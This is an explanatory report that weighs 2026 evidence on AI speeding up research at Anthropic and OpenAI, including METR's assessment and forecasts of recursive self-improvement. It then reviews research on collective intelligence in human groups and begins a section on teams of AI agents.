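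Anthropic's own staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model in October 2026 said they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

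If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). People could therefore sincerely report a twelvefold gain at a company that has only doubled its speed, if they are thinking of the accelerated part of their work when they answer.

METR had objected to such surveys before. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

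### Timing people with and without AI

Much of that distrust goes back to an experiment METR ran in spring 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded their screens while they worked.

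The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% more productive. At those rates, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developer would have guessed 50. The developers could not be blinded to whether they were using AI, but they made their predictions before they knew which tasks would allow it. The result is still the best reason to distrust self-reports, because people were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. It is weak evidence about the speed of research in late 2026, when the tools are much more capable and the users are different.

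METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes problems with repeating the experiment using newer tools. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, or held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helped these people and tasks the most, so leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single task had taken. METR therefore decided to change the experiment's design.

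On 30 November 2026 METR described a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a program for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't leave out an inconvenient task. However, the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another rather than the total benefit of AI, and it uses a task where success is unusually easy to check.

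### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

Faster workers matter to an intelligence explosion only if they speed up progress. In his September guest post for Noahpinion, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that they were not doing so. The number of tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) per researcher had risen 124-fold, but the number of experiments had risen only 1.6-fold.

The figures fit the argument that scarce compute would hold back an explosion driven by software alone, but they don't settle it, because counting experiments would miss any improvement in how they were chosen. The 1.6 figure would represent a considerable speed-up if AI alone had caused the increase and the experiments were as useful as before. But OpenAI was also adding chips, which could explain the additional experiments without any help from AI.

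Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help were short. The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents that need help this often can still save researchers a lot of time, but they cannot run a research programme that lasts months.

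### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

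No outside group had been given this much access before. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, records of how efficient the algorithms had become, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Its staff also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers they considered best informed about measuring acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

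METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times given in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the public had not seen. Anthropic had finished training three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Their absence from Epoch AI's index of public models helps explain why the index could stay on the trend it had followed since 2024 while progress inside Anthropic sped up.

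METR then combined the scores with the other evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The team still did not fully agree.

The index cannot show what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute was not responsible, because compute had not been growing faster than before. METR would also have expected progress to slow as the work got harder, unless some other input grew a great deal, and AI labour is an obvious candidate. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR heard that AI did so mainly by assisting people and seldom by working fully independently.

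METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's old rate of progress is 1 and its new rate is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase by this estimate, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

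METR also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the following twelve months. This directly challenges the objections about scarce chips and data. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its final view.

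### How far the estimate can be trusted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers can check parts of the argument from the published scores, but they have to trust METR for much of the rest, which METR acknowledged was far from ideal. Even with access to the removed material, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

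The figure of 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also suspected that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow, so some of the later acceleration may have been the company catching up. If the baseline rate for that period were a third higher, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

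The AECI also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. In April 2026 METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In a task like that, the existing program defines the correct result. There is no such standard for choosing a promising research question, and METR was less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work.

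METR's estimate may also be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further, and AI may soon take over more of the research. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. In an update on 20 November, METR reported that models' research abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### The responses

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". He promised that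 Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

That policy is one reason it matters whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above a factor of two. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than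 "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on the assessment and the policy, it looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

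The missing evidence also matters because Anthropic had a possible motive to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors might welcome signs of rapid progress, but METR found that the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

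Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, drew much stronger conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He considered a doubled pace in October 2026 to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He wrote that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

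Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast agrees with some others, but it is based on a short data series and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth of the work could take longer to automate than the first half.

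Publicly released models do not settle whether AI progress has sped up. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier AECI trend, but put Claude Opus 4.7, which it released later, only about one point above, within the margin of error. From these scores, sceptics could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. thezvi grants that this reading was valid until METR added the unreleased models. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos, so it could not show how fast the best models were improving. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made the related point that companies have more powerful models than the public does, and far more computing power to run them.

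Naam's objection is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI lacked only research labour, one would expect a 124-fold rise in tokens to have led to many more extra experiments than it did. But METR studied a different company and measured how much its models improved, so both sets of figures may be correct. Anthropic may get more progress from the same amount of AI labour, or each of OpenAI's experiments may have taught its researchers more. We can't tell which explanation is right from METR's assessment, because it covers only Anthropic.

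### Why a doubled rate doesn't settle the question of a runaway

Research that goes twice as fast can stay at that pace, slow down again or keep accelerating. Suppose AI doubles a research team's productivity once, and then the AI's contribution, the number of researchers and the supply of chips all stop growing. With β at 0.5, rising difficulty brings the team back to its original pace by the time software efficiency has risen fourfold. If the original pace was a threefold gain in efficiency per year, this takes about eleven months. Anyone who measured the team's progress at the start of that period would find a doubled rate, even though the boost was temporary.

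A true runaway can also look slow for years. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the pace takes 3.7 years to double, so an explosion would still have been possible even if the pace had not doubled.

Anthropic's outside inputs were still growing. METR found that training compute was growing no faster than before, which rules out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration but doesn't show that the company could have kept up its pace without more chips. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep progress accelerating without growing outside inputs, and progress at a company that buys more chips every year doesn't show whether that can happen.

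A rough calculation suggests that the loop was still too weak. If AI had doubled the effective research effort at Anthropic over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, each point would have added about 4.4%, compared with their threshold of about 15%. But doubling the pace may require more than twice the effort. If λ is 0.6, it would require about 3.2 times as much, or 7.5% per point. Both figures are well below the threshold, though the threshold is uncertain.

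A series of measurements would be more informative than a single one. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from two to three and then to five times the old rate while its compute and staff grew no faster than before, a strengthening feedback loop would be the natural explanation. If the rate stayed near two times the old one, that would look more like a one-off gain from good assistants. METR saw some signs that fully independent AI research would soon play a larger part, and warned that further gains in capability could bring even faster acceleration. Outsiders will need access to unreleased models again to tell these outcomes apart, because the public models did not show the latest change clearly.

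## How does intelligence grow in human groups?

People can do far more today than they could ten thousand years ago, although their brains have hardly changed. Groups account for much of the difference. Over generations, a group can keep and improve knowledge that no member could have worked out alone. Within an hour, a group can also solve a problem better or worse than its members would separately. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses research on both effects to predict the course of AI, but researchers dispute several of the findings.

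### Group life and the primate brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. In *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar argued that there must be a strong reason for an organ that uses so much energy to grow. He proposed that primates need large brains to manage their relationships with one another. Finding food did not seem to be a strong enough reason, because even primates that live on leaves have larger brains than other mammals.

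To test this, he compared the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in reasoning, with that of the rest of the brain in different kinds of monkey and ape. The ratio rose with group size, but not with the amount of fruit in the animals' diet, the size of their range or the difficulty of extracting their food. Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, had suggested that brain and group size are linked because the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can follow at once, and a group that outgrows this limit becomes unstable and splits. Extended to people, the link between neocortex ratio and group size predicts groups of about 150, which according to *The Social Brain* is the typical size of communities in small-scale societies and of personal networks today.

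Dunbar preferred this ratio to other measures of the brain because it predicted group size best. That choice favours his hypothesis, although he reported similar results with the alternatives.

The main challenge to the social brain hypothesis came from a larger sample. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, studied more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. They allowed for body size and for similarities between closely related species. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, while group size, social system and mating system did not improve the prediction of brain size. Finding and eating fruit may take more intelligence, because fruit is scattered, seasonal and often tough-skinned, or fruit may simply supply the energy that a large brain needs. As *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate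 brain size* (Springer Nature Communities) describes, Alex DeCasien began the work after noticing a contradiction between two earlier studies. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species where several males and females live and mate together. Each team had taken its result as support for the social brain hypothesis.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, replied that diet and group life explain different things. In their account, predators make it safer to live in larger groups, larger groups require larger brains, and a richer diet supplies the energy those brains need. Diet would then correlate with brain size without being the reason large brains evolved. This is coherent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since its defenders can count evidence for diet as evidence about how large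 brains get their energy.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) later found a role for both diet and social life. It compared 128 species with a method that allows for slow adaptation, so a species that took up leaf-eating recently counts for less than one that did so long ago. Body size alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size, and diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the rest. Leaf eaters had evolved relatively smaller brains, and species with more complex mating systems relatively larger ones. Contrary to what Dunbar expected, a doubling of group size went with brains 2.7% smaller over the whole 73 million years of the family tree, though this negative effect seemed to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

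Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour correlates with absolute brain size and measures of the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Researchers on both sides have usually assumed that a larger brain means greater intelligence, which is only roughly true. The evidence best supports a mixed explanation, in which complex relationships matter more than the number of companions.

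### Cumulative culture

The growth of the human brain doesn't explain why people with similar brains made stone tools in one age and steam engines in another. For an explanation, anthropologists look to cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, describes the process as a ratchet: people inherit a design, correct a flaw or make it more efficient, and pass on the improved version, so their successors don't have to start again.

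The ratchet depends on people learning accurately from one another, and small children are already unusually good at this. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On tests of copying a solution, communicating or reading someone's intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

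The children had the advantages of being tested by members of their own species and of having spent more than two years among people who talked to them and taught them. The experiment therefore can't separate inborn ability from upbringing. It does show that the children's lead was in learning from others, and that children of this age are not generally cleverer than chimpanzees at handling the physical world.

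The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues call a society that learns this way a "collective brain". Its inventiveness depends less on its cleverest member than on how many people exchange ideas and how well they do so. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three influences on innovation: the size and connectedness of the society, how faithfully people copy, and the variety of ideas and practices among them. Each can also hinder innovation. If everyone copied perfectly, for example, no useful variations would arise.

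### How many people does a technology need?

In *Demography and cultural evolution* (2004), Henrich turned the idea into a model. Each young person tries to copy the most skilled adult. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or talent, and a larger population has more chances to produce one. In a version in which learners sometimes copy their parents instead, the model is:

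change in average skill per generation = *p* × [−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Here *N* is the number of people who share what they know, α is the average loss in copying, β is the spread of the results, and *p* is the share of the time that learners copy the best person. Skill grows if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines below that. If the average loss is five times the spread (α/β = 5), the threshold is about 83 people. It rises to about 616 at seven times the spread and about 1,670 at eight. A technology only slightly harder to copy may need a much larger population to survive.

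Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones believed that the island's technology then declined slowly until Europeans arrived. To explain this decline, Henrich proposed that the islanders were as capable as their mainland relatives but too few to maintain the hardest skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the evidence. They pointed to studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copies only a parent, or only the most common practice, a larger population does not increase skill. They also questioned whether a loss of skill leads to simpler technology. If disease killed the best fishers in a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, the survivors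 might catch only 90. Henrich's explanation requires them to switch to something simpler, such as hand lines. They might equally keep their nets, since they would have fewer people to feed, or they might practise more or trade.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that people in such societies usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful. In the equation, if learners copy the best person only a tenth of the time, *p* is 0.1 and everything happens at a tenth of the speed, but the threshold stays the same. The effect of population disappears only if *p* is exactly zero. This is a good reply to the objection about parents, but it does not address the fishing nets, because the equation describes skill and not people's choice of tools. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations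 of Cumulative Culture*, found that population plays a much smaller role if complexity is defined by how much a technology's parts depend on one another, rather than by how hard the technology is to copy.

Tasmania turned out to be a poor example. The islanders stopped making simple bone tools, but they made canoes, clothes and stone tools more complex than anything they had given up. Henrich and colleagues left the case for a separate paper and argued that little depends on one example. That is true of the general theory, but the model was built to explain Tasmania, which was also its best-known application.

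### Toolkits and experiments

Comparisons between societies give the theory some support. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of tool that ten Pacific island societies used to gather food from the sea at the time of early European contact. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Yap, with about 4,800 people, had 43 kinds, while the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had 19. With only ten societies, a few such exceptions can change the result a good deal.

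*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Mark Collard later joined in criticizing Henrich's model, so the finding is hard to attribute to sympathy for it. By contrast, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risk that food will run out than on population density. It also cites a count by Collard in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population hypothesis.

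Henrich and colleagues object that most of these tests counted the wrong population. The tests used the number of people in one group, but the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours who trade or intermarry. A band of 50 hunters in regular contact with twenty similar bands can draw on the knowledge of about a thousand people. The distinction is reasonable, but researchers can rarely measure past contact well, so they could cite it to explain away results that don't fit the theory.

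Experiments avoid that difficulty because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) had players of a computer game make arrowheads, a simple task, and fishing nets, a complex one. The players watched a demonstration of each task, then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, where they could study one another's results. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. In the smallest groups, knowledge of how to make a good net tended to decay, as Henrich had predicted.

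Having more people to learn from can also hinder progress. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes over several experimental generations, and let each newcomer study the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Newcomers with more predecessors had better planes to copy, but flight distance improved from generation to generation only among those with a single predecessor. That group did about as well as people who practised alone. The researchers suspect that seeing several designs at once overloaded people's memory and made it harder to pick out what was worth copying.

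A large population may therefore help only if people can find the good ideas in it, and even then the benefit is limited. In the model in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, a larger population always innovates faster, but the rate levels off because people must spend more time learning what others have already invented. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews further exceptions, including music and language, which do not clearly change faster in larger populations, and theoretical work in which a population's structure matters more than its size.

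### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Groups also differ in how well they perform on a given day. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups.

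Two studies tested a total of 699 people working in groups. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people, more tasks and an architectural design problem at the end. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One common factor explained 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. It also predicted how well groups did on the final task.

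The intelligence of the members mattered surprisingly little. In the combined data, the correlation between a group's factor and its members' average intelligence was only 0.15, and with the score of its cleverest member 0.19. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none.) Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor either. Three other things did:

- Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26).
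- They did worse if a few people took most of the turns in conversation (−0.41).
- They did better if they included more women (0.23), largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

These correlations are moderate at best. The strongest, for turn-taking, accounts for about 17% of the variation between groups. The researchers also didn't assign people to talk more or less, so good groups may share the conversation because the work is going well.

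Critics questioned both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from several samples and found weak support for a single factor. They argued that a few groups making little effort on every task could create the appearance of one. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three new studies with 312 people and found almost the reverse of the original result. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped.

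*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis so far, supports the original claim. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found a common factor that predicted performance on other tasks. It also found that the way a group worked together mattered more than the skill of its members, and that social perceptiveness again explained the advantage of groups with more women. However, two of the five researchers, Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the 2010 study, and a meta-analysis shares any weakness common to its studies, such as tasks that reward effort more than thought. The factor's existence now looks fairly secure, but how much it depends on individual ability is less certain, and a new test by researchers from both sides of the debate would be more useful than another reanalysis.

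### Reasoning as argument

Psychologists have long known that people tend to find reasons for what they already believe and overlook reasons against it. In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded. On this view, the bias is useful rather than a defect, because one-sided reasons help an advocate. If each member of a group makes the best case for a different view and all of them examine the others' cases critically, the group can reach a sound conclusion without any member being impartial.

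A famous logic problem shows the difference. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

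Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a problem of this type to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. This can't be just a matter of one member knowing the answer and telling the rest. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the problem, a group of five has a 38% chance of containing at least one solver, and a group of six 43%. Many groups must have assembled the answer from partial insights in the discussion. (The figure of 9% comes from three people, so the comparison is rough, but even a true rate of 15% would predict only 56 to 62%.)

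People also judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked participants to solve problems and give their reasons, then showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

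These results fit Mercier and Sperber's theory but do not establish what reasoning evolved for. An ability that evolved for planning a hunt could also work better in discussion. The card problem also favours group discussion because anyone who sees the correct answer can prove it to the others. On questions of taste or policy, where nobody can prove an answer, discussion among people who already lean the same way often makes their views more extreme.

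### When groups do worse

Groups are poor at using information that only one member has. Suppose three people must choose between two candidates, Adams and Baker. All three know the same three points in favour of Baker, and each knows a different two of the six points in favour of Adams. Each person therefore prefers Baker, although the group has twice as many reasons to choose Adams. Discussion should reveal this, but people tend to talk about what they all know already. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of such problems. Groups with the information divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information.

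Groups that brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, even after researchers remove duplicates. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that much of the loss comes from waiting for a turn to speak. While people listen to others, they forget their own ideas or stop looking for new ones.

### Independent and shared errors

Groups can also decide without discussion, by voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury does worse.

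The accuracy gained by majority voting depends mostly on jurors voting independently. If three jurors who are each right 60% of the time vote independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

Now suppose the jurors all hear the same evidence, and in one case out of five it is misleading. In those cases each juror is right 30% of the time. In the other cases each is right 67.5% of the time. Each juror's average is still 60% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 67.5%), but the jurors now tend to be wrong in the same cases.

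| Jurors | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

The evidence that jurors share hardly affects the accuracy of a small jury, but it limits the accuracy of a large one, where the majority is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it isn't. Adding another thousand jurors to a large jury would not make it more accurate, but hearing a witness with different evidence might.

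### Social influence

Jurors can also lose their independence by listening to one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for numerical estimates, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw no one else's answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became hardly more accurate.

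Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 130 and 150. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100, which is the members' average squared error of 1,100 minus a variance of 1,000. After talking, they guess 105, 108, 112 and 115. The true value is now outside the range of their guesses, but the average is still 110 and its squared error is still 100, which is now 114.5 minus 14.5. Someone who consulted the group would get the same answer as before but would probably trust it more because the members agree more closely.

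In this example, the individuals' average squared error fell from 1,100 to 114.5. The psychologist Simon Farrell argued in 2011 that social influence had also benefited individuals in the Zurich data. Influence can improve the average as well. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that group estimates became more accurate in networks where everyone had equal influence. One reason is that people who started out nearly right changed their answers less than others did, which pulled the average towards the truth. Where one central person influenced everyone, the group's error was more likely to grow. So whether influence is concentrated in a few people matters more than how much people influence one another.

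### The cost of coordination

Working in a group also reduces how much each person contributes, even when everyone agrees. Early in the twentieth century, the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that eight men pulling on a rope together exerted only about half the total force they exerted when pulling separately. This was partly because they did not all pull at the same moment, and partly because some made less effort. In later experiments, blindfolded people pulled less hard when they wrongly believed that others were pulling behind them.

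Mental work needs more coordination than pulling a rope. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification, but the reasons behind it are sound. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy with it, the team has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep one another informed. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of people who might need to talk, a team of 10 has 45, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

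Suppose five programmers have ten person-months of work left and will finish in two months. Their manager adds five more people, who contribute nothing for the first month and a half while each takes up half of one colleague's time. In that period the original five complete 3.75 person-months of work. The full team of ten then needs more than another half-month for the remaining 6.25, and finishes a few days later than the original five would have done. With 30 person-months of work left, the same newcomers would shorten the project from six months to a little over four. The law therefore applies to projects close to their deadline, when training has no time to pay off. (In the growth equation for research, a λ below 1 stands for losses of this kind.)

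### Large and small scientific teams

Scientists have moved towards larger teams despite these costs. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Team papers were cited more than single-author papers, and the gap was growing. Teams had also become more likely to produce the most influential work, which in some fields had once come mainly from individuals.

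Citation counts per paper don't show whether four scientists achieve more together than apart. That would require comparing one paper by four people with all the papers the same four would have written alone. Teams may also have grown because there is more to know. If a scientist needs longer to master even one speciality, a problem that spans three of them requires three people.

Team size also affects the kind of work teams do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it drew on, as if it had replaced that work. If seven later papers cite a paper but not its sources, three cite both, and ten cite only the sources, its disruption score is (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to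 1. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work and drew on older, less popular ideas, while large teams tended to develop recent, well-known ones.

The researchers found most of the effect within individual careers, as the same scientists moved between smaller and larger teams, so the difference does not arise only because unusual people prefer small teams. Choice of topic explained only a small part of it. However, a paper that cites many sources is more likely to share at least one of them with any later paper that cites it, which lowers its score regardless of how original it is. If large teams cite more sources, some of their apparent caution may come from the scoring method.

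## Do many AI agents working together outperform one?

Teams of AI agents often beat a single agent, but in many published comparisons the team also used far more computation. There is good evidence that teams can reach the same result sooner, mixed evidence that they can get a better result from the same amount of computation, and little evidence that they can reach results no single agent reaches. Like groups of people, teams of agents also lose some effort to coordination, and a large team can do worse than a small one.

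### How developers combine agents

Developers mostly use four methods:

- Independent attempts: several agents work on the same problem without any contact. A program then picks the most common answer or, if it can check answers automatically, the best one.
- A coordinator with workers: one agent divides the task, gives each worker a part and combines what the workers send back.
- Debate: the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds. A vote or a judge then decides.
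- Free messaging: the agents share a message board or a folder, and each decides what to post, what to read and when to change course.

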